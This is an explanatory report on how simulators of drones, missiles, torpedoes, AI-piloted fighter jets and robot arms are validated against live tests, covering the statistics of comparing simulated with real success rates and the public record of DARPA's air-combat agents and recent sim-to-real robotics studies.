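The buyer has learned that the simulator is too optimistic, but still can't tell whether the drone meets its requirement. A drone that wins exactly 90% of its engagements would lose at least six of forty about 21% of the time.

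The simulator's error could still be within its three-point limit, since a real rate of 94.3%, the top of the interval, would be only 2.7 points below 97%. But the best estimate of the error is 12 points, and the simulator clearly fails an equivalence test. Because the conclusion depends on the test used, testers should choose the test before they see the results.

The interval also leaves out systematic errors. The manual requires validation reports to estimate these, by rough calculation if necessary. For example, the range's tracking equipment might place every drone a metre too far north. If only the interceptor's position came from that equipment, every closest approach could be wrong by up to a metre. The half-metre limit on closest approach would then be useless until someone recalibrated the equipment.

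### Updating the simulator and testing again

The engineers must next find out why the simulator was wrong. Suppose the flight records show that the real camera found attackers at an average of 510 metres instead of 800. The engineers adjust the simulated camera until its detection distances match the flights, then rerun all forty engagements many times. The simulated win rate falls to 86%, one point above the 85% in the live trials.

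These flights cannot validate the simulator. The engineers adjusted its camera to fit them, so some agreement was inevitable. They might also have fitted conditions peculiar to those days, such as unusual haze. Under the manual, programs may not validate a simulator with data that anyone used to create, fit or train it.

Testers need new flights, or flights they set aside earlier. They could have chosen 15 of the 40 at random, kept them from the engineers, and used only the other 25 to improve the camera. They would learn little about the win rate from 15 flights, but quite a lot about detection distance. They could also use those flights for only one test. If the simulator failed it and the engineers used the results to adjust the simulator again, testers would need fresh data for the next version.

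The original 970 wins came from a simulator with the wrong camera, so they no longer support fielding the drone. Testers have to repeat the 1,000 runs on the new version. If the drone wins about 860 of them, it falls short of its requirement in simulation too.

### A missile and a torpedo

Published defence validations often leave out the results because weapon performance is secret. *Comparing M&S Output to Live Test Data*, a briefing on a missile that bursts into fragments, gives an unusually full account of the validation's design. To check whether simulated bursts matched real ones, analysts counted the holes that fragments made in metal plates, since counts carry more information than hits and misses.

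The testers varied the target's distance and angle across 60 live points, covering every combination of the chosen settings. The analysts then simulated each point 100 times, for a total of 6,000 runs. Distance clearly affected the number of holes, while angle had little effect. A few live shots fell outside the range of their simulated repeats, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the hypothesis that live and simulated results came from the same distribution (p < 0.01). The published values are notional, so the briefing is more useful as an example of how to do such a comparison than as evidence of how good the simulator was.

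The few live shots outside the simulated range are weaker evidence against the simulator than they may seem. Even if the simulator were perfect, each live shot would have about a 2% chance of being more extreme than all 100 repeats, so testers should expect about one such shot in 60. The analysts could have judged these shots better with the full set of simulated results, but they had only the average, minimum and maximum for each point. Knowing where the simulator went wrong would also have helped, and the guidebook suggests finding out with a regression on the combined data that includes whether each result was live or simulated as a factor. If that factor mattered only at long distances, the simulator might still be usable at short ones.

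The Navy has a similar problem with torpedoes, which are expensive to fire. In *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, Metts and Miller (2023) developed a way to compare in-water firings with runs from a Navy simulation facility. They fit one statistical model to the live results and another to the simulated ones, each predicting the chance of a hit from the test conditions. They then test whether the two models' coefficients, which measure the effect of each condition, could plausibly be the same. They study how well their method works but give no hit rates.

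To do so, they generated artificial data in which every coefficient was twice as large in the live data as in the simulated data. With 60 live trials and 90 simulated runs, one version of their test detected the difference only 10% to 12% of the time, and another about 43% of the time. With 400 live trials and 600 simulated runs, both detected it at least 98% of the time. They deliberately made the difference small, so low power was expected. But a test program of 60 torpedo firings would be large and could still easily miss an error like this one.

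### Beyond the live data

The simulated torpedo runs covered two versions of the weapon's software, but the live firings covered only one. Metts and Miller conclude that agreement between the simulated and live results would at best justify accrediting the simulator for the version used in the live firings. Their method can adjust for the mismatch when it compares the two sets of data, but it can't supply live evidence about the other version.

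Gilmore's 2016 memo called extrapolation "extremely dangerous" when the important physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly from those in the validated conditions. The current manual is somewhat more permissive. Where live data are unavailable, it suggests alternatives such as comparing the simulator with a more detailed model, expert review and sensitivity analysis, but it requires testers to discuss the results in those conditions as subject to limitations.

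Sensitivity analysis means varying an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. Suppose intelligence analysts believe that a new enemy drone has a wingspan between 0.5 and 1.2 metres, and testers have no example to fly against. The testers can simulate both extremes. If the interceptor wins 96% of engagements against the large version and 93% against the small one, the uncertainty about wingspan probably doesn't matter much. If it wins only 70% against the small one, the buyer needs better intelligence before relying on any single figure. The analysis assumes that the simulator handles small drones correctly, and nobody has checked this.

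### Validating the parts

Some systems are too large, costly or dangerous to test whole, so testers may have to fall back on structural validation, which means checking the simulator part by part. According to the manual, laboratory tests may suit some parts even if they would not suit the whole. For the interceptor, engineers could mount the camera on a tower to photograph target drones, measure the motors' thrust on a bench and test the radio link across a field.

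They can also use some real parts instead of modelling them. IDA's *AIM-9X a Modeling Simulation Success Story* describes an air-to-air missile simulation that combined the missile's actual flight software with a synthetic infrared target and simulated components. The interceptor's simulator could likewise run the drone's real policy. This would rule out any mismatch between the simulated and real policies, but the policy would still be reacting to simulated images and wind.

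The difficulty comes when engineers combine the parts. Suppose the camera finds 95% of attackers in its tests, and the guidance and motors catch 95% of the attackers they are sent after. If the failures are independent, the interceptor should win about 90.3% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The National Academies similarly warned that a simulation that estimates a system's reliability from its components seemed useful only if operational experience had already given good estimates for each component and it was reasonable to assume the components were independent.

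If the two failure rates are both 5%, the interceptor's win rate must be between 90% and 95%, however the failures depend on each other. Interactions can lower the win rate much further by changing the failure rates themselves. The motors might shake the camera and blur its images, so that it finds only 85% of attackers in flight. Or the camera might find some attackers late, leaving the guidance less time than it had in any of its own tests. The tower test and the bench test can each be accurate and still reveal neither problem.

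A few flights of the whole system are therefore very valuable, even if there are too few to estimate a win rate. Gilmore's memo stressed validating the integrated system more than its separate components. Five flights of the complete interceptor would probably expose a badly shaking camera, because its images would be blurred on every flight. But if an interaction occurs in only one engagement out of fifty, the chance of seeing it in five flights is about 10%.

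## How air combat agents moved from simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Flying a complete system can expose faults that tests of its parts miss. The US military has run such flights with software agents that pilot fighter jets, and has publicly described much of the work. Developers trained the agents in simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. In 2020 one agent beat an experienced pilot in simulation, and by the end of 2022 others were flying a real F-16.

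### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019 to build trust in autonomous air combat. It also ran a preliminary contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built around JSBSim, an open-source model of aircraft flight. Eight teams entered agents, each of which flew a simulated F-16. The teams came from Aurora, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

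The laboratory supplied practice opponents. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Another chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

At the first event, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the contest. Two months later, pilots thought the agents' flying was close to basic fighter manoeuvres. Heron, a small company, trained the eventual winner, Falco, by reinforcement learning. Over about five weeks, Falco fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. Heron gave these agents different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, so that Falco would have to beat many styles of flying.

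The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. Falco shot down other agents 213 times and was shot down 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It then fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Falco won all five fights, and Banger never got off a shot.

Five fights is a small sample. Falco won all five, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate against this pilot runs from about 48% to 100%, and it assumes the fights were independent even though Banger was changing his tactics as he went. The result was not unique to Falco, however. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lockheed Martin's runner-up also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

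### What the simulator gave the agents and left out

The simulator made aiming unusually easy, although the contest's commentators credited Falco with superhuman aim. Pope and colleagues explain that every agent received its opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor noise, along with how much damage the opponent had taken.

The simulated aircraft also had no guns. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of where its aircraft's nose pointed. It never had to decide when to fire or allow for the time shells take to arrive. At 1,000 feet, one degree is about 17 feet, so a sensor that misplaced the opponent by 20 feet could have turned a hit into a miss.

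Falco's main tactic was to fly straight at its opponent, damage it head-on and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and restrict head-on shots. The rules are partly for training safety, but the Center for Public Integrity notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris. In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as either aircraft ran out of health, so debris could not hurt the winner.

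The tactic could still be useful in a real war, where the training rules would not apply. Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy, and an uncrewed jet might be worth risking in a way that a crewed one is not. But some of Falco's wins may have depended on the simulator leaving out a danger, and the score cannot show how many.

The comparison with a human is also hard to interpret. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a tight turn. A pilot in a real aircraft would probably have flown worse under those forces, so the simulation may have made Banger too strong an opponent for Falco. His training may have made him a weaker one. He said he might be uncomfortable flying into positions where he could collide with something, and that the agent would exploit this. A pilot who practiced against Falco for a few weeks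 might well lose that reluctance.

Unlike Falco, Banger could learn between fights. In the fifth, he led the fight down towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft automatically lost. This was a good idea because Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had concentrated on fixing the problem before the finals, and Falco stayed above the minimum.

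Each of these features weakens a premise that anyone would need in order to infer real wins from Falco's simulated ones:

| Feature of the simulation | Premise it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data on both aircraft | The simulator matches the world where it matters | Real sensors are noisy and sometimes lose the target |
| A damage cone in place of a gun | The simulator matches the world where it matters | Real shells take time to arrive, and someone must choose when to fire |
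| No danger from debris | The wins do not depend on the simulator's errors | A head-on pass could destroy both aircraft |
| No physical strain on the pilot, and only five fights | The simulated opponents behave as real ones will | Strain would make a pilot worse, and practice would make one better |
| One-on-one fights with guns only | The tested conditions cover the conditions of use | Real air combat can involve missiles and several aircraft on each side |

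Lockheed Martin's team found another weakness when it moved its agent to a different type of graphics processor. Given the same inputs, the same neural network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted fifty times per simulated second, so these differences compounded and sometimes turned a win into a loss or a loss into a win. The team suspected rounding in the hardware and truncated the numbers after a few decimal places. Since such a small error can reverse the result, a live fight can't be expected to end the same way as one simulated run, which is another reason to simulate each live trial many times.

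### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size jets. It skipped the small aircraft because the Air Force Test Pilot School in California had a suitable jet, the X-62A VISTA. This is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. An agent can fly it while a safety pilot on board is ready to take over.

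In early December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each flew agents on the X-62A test aircraft, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Aviationist counts 12 flights that month across ACE and a separate Air Force program. ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated adversaries, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. The aircraft's weapons were also simulated.

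These flights could therefore test whether a real F-16 responded to the agents' commands as the simulated one had. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the team had no major issues but did see "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. DARPA did not say what the differences were or whether they would have changed who won.

A crewed F-16 took over as the opponent in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the agents started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. That is dangerously close, but still twenty times the distance of Falco's closest passes. The simulator's scoring also favoured getting close, since a shot from 2,000 feet did only 40% as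 much damage per second as one from 500. An agent that has to keep its distance therefore can't simply repeat the tactic that won the AlphaDogfight Trials.

The live agents had other new limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that those simulations had no rules to stop the agents from overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live flights. Agents that aren't allowed to turn as hard could win less often, so the earlier wins aren't a reliable guide to how often the agents that flew would win, even in simulation.

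Kohler reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) says that crews could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and could switch between versions of an agent in the air. This is very useful for development because engineers can fix a fault the same day, but it makes the flights harder to use as evidence about a win rate because the results come from many versions of the software. Kohler does not say how many of the changed lines affected the policies rather than other software, such as the safety rules around them.

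The safety record is the best-documented result. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights, and Hefron said they had not needed to take control during the earlier flights either. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that takeovers would be rare. If pilots needed to take over on one flight in eight, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no takeovers in 21 flights.

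### What officials have not published

Officials would not say who won the live dogfights, citing national security. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that Hefron also argued that the question misses the point, because the team had many test objectives and mainly wanted to show that it could test such agents safely in air combat. His answer is reasonable for a research program, because DARPA was not asking anyone to field the agents based on these fights.

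A live win rate would be important evidence of whether simulated wins carry over to real aircraft, but it would need to be compared with the simulated win rate of the same version of the agent, from the same starting positions and under the same safety rules. Suppose an agent won seven of ten live dogfights. If it won 70% of its simulated fights, the live result would match the simulation. If it won 95% in simulation and that rate held in live fights, it would have only about a 1% chance of winning seven or fewer of ten, so the simulator would look badly optimistic. DARPA and the Air Force have published neither a live win rate nor a comparable simulated one.

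They have also left out how many dogfights took place, how they scored hits and how the starting positions varied. The number of flights is a little unclear too. Defense One reports that the 21 flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. In the most direct public statement on the question, Hefron told reporters in 2024 that there were still gaps between simulated and real tests, but he did not say how large they were.

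The agents still had perfect knowledge of their opponent when they flew against a crewed aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the agent on the X-62A received the other aircraft's state directly instead of working it out from sensors. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that this state may contain fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits of data every second. He also lists contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the conditions the X-62A work had not yet included.

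### Missile evasion and a real sensor

Lockheed Martin's own agents first took direct control of the X-62A in late 2025, in a project called Have Remy. The company announced the results in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). Its engineers worked with students at the Test Pilot School to train the agents to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions. The students then flew the agents through more than 100 test points, which the company says demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer".

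Aerospace America, which interviewed participants, reports that Lockheed Martin began with dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations. It varied the conditions at random, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had already met. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the aircraft, over about six flights. On each run, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed over control. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

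Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes one run in which the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and evaded it without the pilot's help. Because the missile was simulated, these tests could show whether the real jet turned and dived as it had in simulation, but not whether the manoeuvre would defeat a real missile. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, the escape rates in the simulator and in the air would both be too high, even if they matched.

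The participants mainly wanted to know whether their training method carried over to real flight, and all three whom Aerospace America interviewed agreed that it did. The escape rate mattered less to them, partly because some scenarios were impossible to survive. The agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling and then pulling hard. But to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

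We can learn little about transfer from that manoeuvre. If the agent did the same thing in the simulator, it transferred very well. Flying that looks familiar to pilots is not much better evidence. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) reports that Brazilian fighter pilots recognised tactics from their own training when they watched simulated agents fight, but it lists the lack of any comparison with real flight data as a limitation.

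To support its claim of robust transfer, Lockheed Martin could publish the following for each test point:

- the version of the agent and the starting conditions
- the path that the aircraft flew, how near the missile came and whether a safety limit ended the run
- the same measurements from many simulated repeats, run before the flight
- the largest difference that the team had decided in advance to accept.

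The company probably has much of this. It says that students gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated performance, and that engineers could recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation after a flight and use this to develop updates. This is a good way to improve a simulator, but flights used to improve it can no longer validate it, so the simulated repeats need to be run before any updates.

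More than 100 test points would be a fair sample for a single agent. If it escaped 80% of missiles in simulation, 100 live runs would measure its live escape rate to within about 8 percentage points. If those runs were split evenly among five agents, each would have only 20, and the uncertainty would grow to about 18 points. The flight paths would be more informative because each run provides thousands of positions and speeds to compare, though these are not independent.

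In April 2026, Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School began replacing the agents' perfect knowledge with data from a real sensor. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered into position for an intercept. The agents carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights. The company calls them successful but does not say how close the aircraft had to get, how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The Air Force plans to add a radar next, as The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports.

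These intercepts remove one of the simulator's largest simplifications, perfect information, and may be more useful for a fielding decision than another dogfight that keeps it. The interceptor drone's buyer would face the same problem if the drone's policy had trained on the attacker's exact position but then had to find the attacker with a camera.

### One policy on five simulated aircraft

The Air Force expects the X-62A work to inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Those jets will not handle exactly like an F-16, so it matters how well a policy performs on an aircraft other than the one it trained on. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested this in a simulator of air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire missiles at opponents the pilots can't see.

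The policy in their experiment doesn't move the control surfaces itself. It asks for a change in heading, altitude or speed and decides whether to fire, and a conventional controller turns the request into movements of the rudder, throttle and so on. Each type of aircraft needs its own controller settings. Sun and Tan took a policy trained only on the F-16, froze it, and had it fight a scripted opponent 960 times with each of five aircraft. They then repeated the fights with the F-16's settings in every aircraft, and did the same for a policy trained on all five. The win rates were:

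| Policy and controller settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F-16, matched settings | 52.8% | 47.4% | 22.0% | 80.1% | 32.5% |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 settings | 53.1% | 24.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Trained on all five, matched settings | 65.9% | 52.9% | 33.5% | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Trained on all five, F-16 settings | 65.6% | 35.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 44.7% |

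With controller settings matched to each aircraft, the F-16 policy performed best in the F-22, which it had never flown. With the F-16's settings, it lost or drew all 960 fights in the F-22. The policy and opponent were the same in both conditions, so the controller settings caused the difference. Chance cannot explain it, because the two conditions are identical for the F-16 and its results differed by only 0.3 points.

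Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate but gave almost no protection against the wrong settings in the F-22 or F/A-18. This is a reason for some caution about the randomised training in Have Remy. Varied training can prepare a policy for differences like those in its training, but it may do little about mismatches elsewhere in the aircraft.

Every aircraft in the table is a JSBSim model, so these results show transfer only between simulated aircraft. The radars and missiles are also simplified, and Sun and Tan could recover only the totals from their archived runs. We therefore can't use the drop from 80% to zero to estimate how much a policy's win rate would fall on a real jet. But the drop does show that a win rate applies to a policy with a particular aircraft and controller. If the interceptor's manufacturer changed its motor controllers after the 1,000 runs, the 970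 wins would describe a different drone from the one the buyer would get.

Sun and Tan could also restore most of the lost wins because they knew which settings were wrong. With a real aircraft, engineers would first have to find the mismatch, and live flights are the most dependable way to do that.

### What the flights support

The public evidence supports the claim that these agents could fly a real fighter and that engineers could find and correct faults quickly. That was not obvious in November 2019, when the agents could barely stay in the air. It matters because testers can't measure a live win rate until they can fly the system safely and often. But the flights had safety pilots on board, and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no established way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

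No public data show that the simulated scores held up in real aircraft. The live win rates may be excellent, and officials with access to them can judge that much better than anyone who has read only the press releases.

An interceptor with a similar public record would have flown its own policy outdoors, chased real targets without an accident and received software fixes within hours. The buyer would have good reason to pay for forty matched trials, but still wouldn't know whether its 97% success rate in simulation would be 95% or 80% in the air.

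## How well simulation has predicted the performance of robots and vehicles

Officials kept the live results of the air combat programs secret, but civilian robotics researchers publish theirs. Since 2024, several groups have run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compared the success rates. Most of these robots are arms that move objects around on tables, which is a very different task from chasing a drone. The comparisons are still some of the best public evidence of how much simulated and real success rates can differ.

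### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, meaning how much the simulated world differs from the real one, from the performance gap, also called the sim-to-real gap. The interceptor's buyer cares about the performance gap, which can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a good policy may cope with the differences. But each common source of error can change a win rate differently.

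**Contact and friction.** Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and simplify friction, so a simulated gripper may hold a cup that would slip from a real one. The interceptor touches its target only once. If the simulator counts every contact as a win, but one in twenty is a glancing blow that leaves the attacker flying, a simulated win rate of 97% corresponds to a real win rate of about 92%.

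Simplified aerodynamic models can't fully capture turbulent air. Suppose unmodelled drag cuts the interceptor's top speed from 55 metres per second to 50. Head-on engagements hardly change, but when the interceptor chases a 45-metre-per-second attacker from behind, it closes at 5 metres per second instead of 10 and takes twice as long to catch up. The win rate falls mainly against the fastest attackers, so an average over all attacker speeds could hide the drop.

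Many simulators add sensor noise that is independent from one camera frame to the next. Suppose an interceptor drone's estimate of an attacking drone's position is off by about a metre in each frame. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 frames cuts the error to about 20 centimetres, which is accurate enough for a hit because the drones touch if their centres pass within 60 centimetres. Real errors often persist between frames. If glare shifts all 25 estimates the same way, averaging doesn't help and the interceptor misses.

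Simulated motors often respond instantly, but real motors, cameras and radio links all add delay. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the distance to the attacker shrinks by 3 metres during a 50-millisecond delay. A policy can allow for this if the attacker flies straight, so delay reduces the win rate most against attackers that swerve.

As a drone wears, its parts loosen and its ageing battery supplies less power at peak demand. Simulators seldom model either effect, so the simulated win rate applies to a new drone, and the real rate gradually falls until someone replaces the worn parts.

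Simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns or react in simple ways. A policy can learn to rely on this, which makes its win rate higher in simulation than it would be around real people.

Simulation errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. In the driving study *Cam2Sim* (2026), researchers tested a neural network that steers from camera images on a real vehicle, in an ordinary simulator, and in the same kind of simulator with camera views reconstructed from real recordings. The network failed to complete the scenario in all three runs in the ordinary simulator. With the reconstructed views, it completed all three runs and followed a path closer to the real vehicle's. The researchers call these results preliminary. If the images made no difference, three successes and three failures would divide this way about one time in twenty. Still, a team that trusted the ordinary simulator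 might have rejected a capable network.

### Ranking, success rates and ways of failing

Suppose engineers have four versions of the interceptor's policy and know how each performs in simulation and in reality:

| Policy | Simulated win rate | Real win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 45% |
| B | 75% | 55% |
| C | 85% | 65% |
| D | 95% | 75% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly but overstates every win rate by 20 points. An engineer could use it to pick the best policy, D, but a buyer who used it to check the 90% requirement would wrongly accept D, which wins 95% of engagements in simulation and only 75% in reality.

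Most of the studies below report the Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the simulated and real rates fit a straight line. To calculate it, researchers subtract each set's average from its rates, which here leaves −15, −5, 5 and 15 in both sets. They multiply each policy's two numbers and add the products, which gives 500. They then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which is also 500, so *r* is 1. Subtracting the averages removed the 20-point error, so the error does not affect *r*. *r* would also be 1 if every simulated win rate were half the real one.

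Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, partly because a little noise can change *r* a lot when the policies are about equally good. A rank violation occurs when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real success rates. The measure is the average of each policy's largest violation. For the table it is zero. If the simulator had swapped the scores of B and C, each would have a violation of 10 points and the others none, so the mean would be 5 points, or 0.05, and the correlation would drop to 0.8.

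Testers could subtract a constant 20-point error, but they would need live trials to measure it. The error also can't stay constant for good policies. Any policy that won more than 80% of its real engagements would score 100% in this simulator, so the simulator couldn't rank policies in the range where the buyer has to decide.

Neither measure shows whether a policy fails for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. Policy D might lose its simulated engagements because it finds the attacker late, but lose its real engagements because it overshoots. Engineers relying on the simulation could then spend months improving the camera when the problem was in the guidance.

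### Robot arms in conventional simulators

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks in which robots pick up cans, move objects and open drawers. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands much as the real one had, then put photographs of the real background and surfaces into the simulated images, without trying to copy the real scenes exactly. For six policies on one type of robot, the average *r* was 0.92 and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.056. This was a good result, but the six included one policy from the very beginning of its training and one that had finished. Such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get.

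SIMPLER is meant to compare policies, not to predict their absolute success rates. In a test of three policies on the drawer tasks, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 13.6 points even with the best settings. That difference would be far too large for the interceptor, which has a margin of 5.7 points.

The simulated robot's appearance mattered a lot. The policy Octo-Base had a success rate of 0% with the arm's original simulated colours and 29.3% with a retouched version. To check whether this was only a fault in the simulator, Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance again fell more than another policy's, which suggests that the weakness seen in simulation was real.

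Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that automated trials on real robots agreed better than SIMPLER did with real trials run by people. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average *r* was 0.40 for SIMPLER, compared with 0.73 and 0.79 for the simulators VLA-Arena and REALM. The policies and tasks differed from those in the original SIMPLER study, so this doesn't refute the earlier 0.92, but it is a reason not to assume that a simulator's correlation will hold for new policies. Some of the disagreement may also come from the real trials. Each policy's success rate under a given kind of change was based on only about 45 of them, so it could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points.

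The averages combine conditions with very different results. VLA-Arena had an *r* of 0.99 when the researchers reworded the robots' instructions, but 0.24 when they changed the lighting and image quality. It also mispredicted which change would lower the policies' success rates most. Unfamiliar objects lowered them most on the real robot, but had a much smaller effect in VLA-Arena, where rearranging the scene lowered them most. REALM got this order right. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might have focused the next round of training on rearranged scenes instead of unfamiliar objects.

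### Simulators made from video

A newer kind of simulator, often called a world model, learns from recordings instead of using hand-written physics. Engineers train a video-generating network on footage of robots. Given an image of the scene and the robot's next movements, the network generates the images the robot's cameras would record. The robot's control policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Engineers don't have to model every object by hand, but the network can generate physically impossible events.

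Google DeepMind built a simulator from its Veo video model to test its Gemini Robotics policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used it to predict how eight versions of the policy would perform on five tasks, then checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. It simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one clip an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each simulated trial lasted only eight seconds.

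Other video models overestimate how often a robot will succeed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it compared made tasks too easy, though it had only five real trials for each policy and task. *PlayWorld* (2026), which reports an *r* of 0.88, describes how generated successes that would not happen in reality can distort the predicted rates. A buyer therefore can't assume that a video model's errors will be underestimates.

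*Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that the average *r* of a model combining vision and touch rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the model was also trained on data about the physical state of the scene. The highest correlation comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each. But its model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies did not have to react to generated images. This tests whether the model can predict the result of given actions, which is easier than predicting what a policy will do when small errors in the images lead it to act differently.

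| Study | Simulator | Policies | Trials | Pearson *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Conventional | 6 | About 1,500 in the whole study, which also covers a second robot | 0.92 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Three conventional ones | 5 | 1,115 real | 0.40 to 0.79 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Video model | 8 | More than 1,600 real | 0.86 for one policy across four kinds of change to the scene |
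| *Physical Canvas* | Vision and touch model | 3 | 60 scenes per policy and task | 0.89 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Video model, given the actions | 6 | 540 real | 0.98 |

Video models may be more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for estimating success rates. Choromanski and colleagues generated hazardous scenes and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. They then recreated the scene with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. This use doesn't need an accurate success rate, because one confirmed failure is enough to show a problem. Finding no failures in the video model would be much weaker evidence that the policy is safe.

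According to *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the models are also poor at predicting how and when policies fail. The study tested seven models, mostly against a conventional simulator, so its main results show how well they reproduce that simulator rather than reality. The best model had an *r* of 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Two runs of the conventional simulator, compared with each other, gave 0.94 and 0.90, so chance cannot explain the model's lower figures.

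They also looked for small changes that turn success into failure. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of conditions, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. This would be a serious fault in a simulator that helped to set the interceptor's wind limit, because the simulated win rate might barely change even if the real one collapsed between 9 and 10 metres per second.

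### Drone racing

Racing is closer to the interceptor's job, and it is probably the best example of flying skill that carried over from simulation. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy learned to fly in a simulator, and the engineers then used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator:

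1. They flew the drone around the track for about 50 seconds while cameras in the hall recorded its true position.
2. They compared its true position and motion with its own estimates, and its real accelerations with the simulated ones.
3. They built statistical models of both errors and added them to the simulator.
4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

The corrected simulator generated many plausible versions of the errors in the drone's estimates, because those errors varied from flight to flight. Errors in the drone's acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the simulator predicted each one from the five most similar moments in the flight data.

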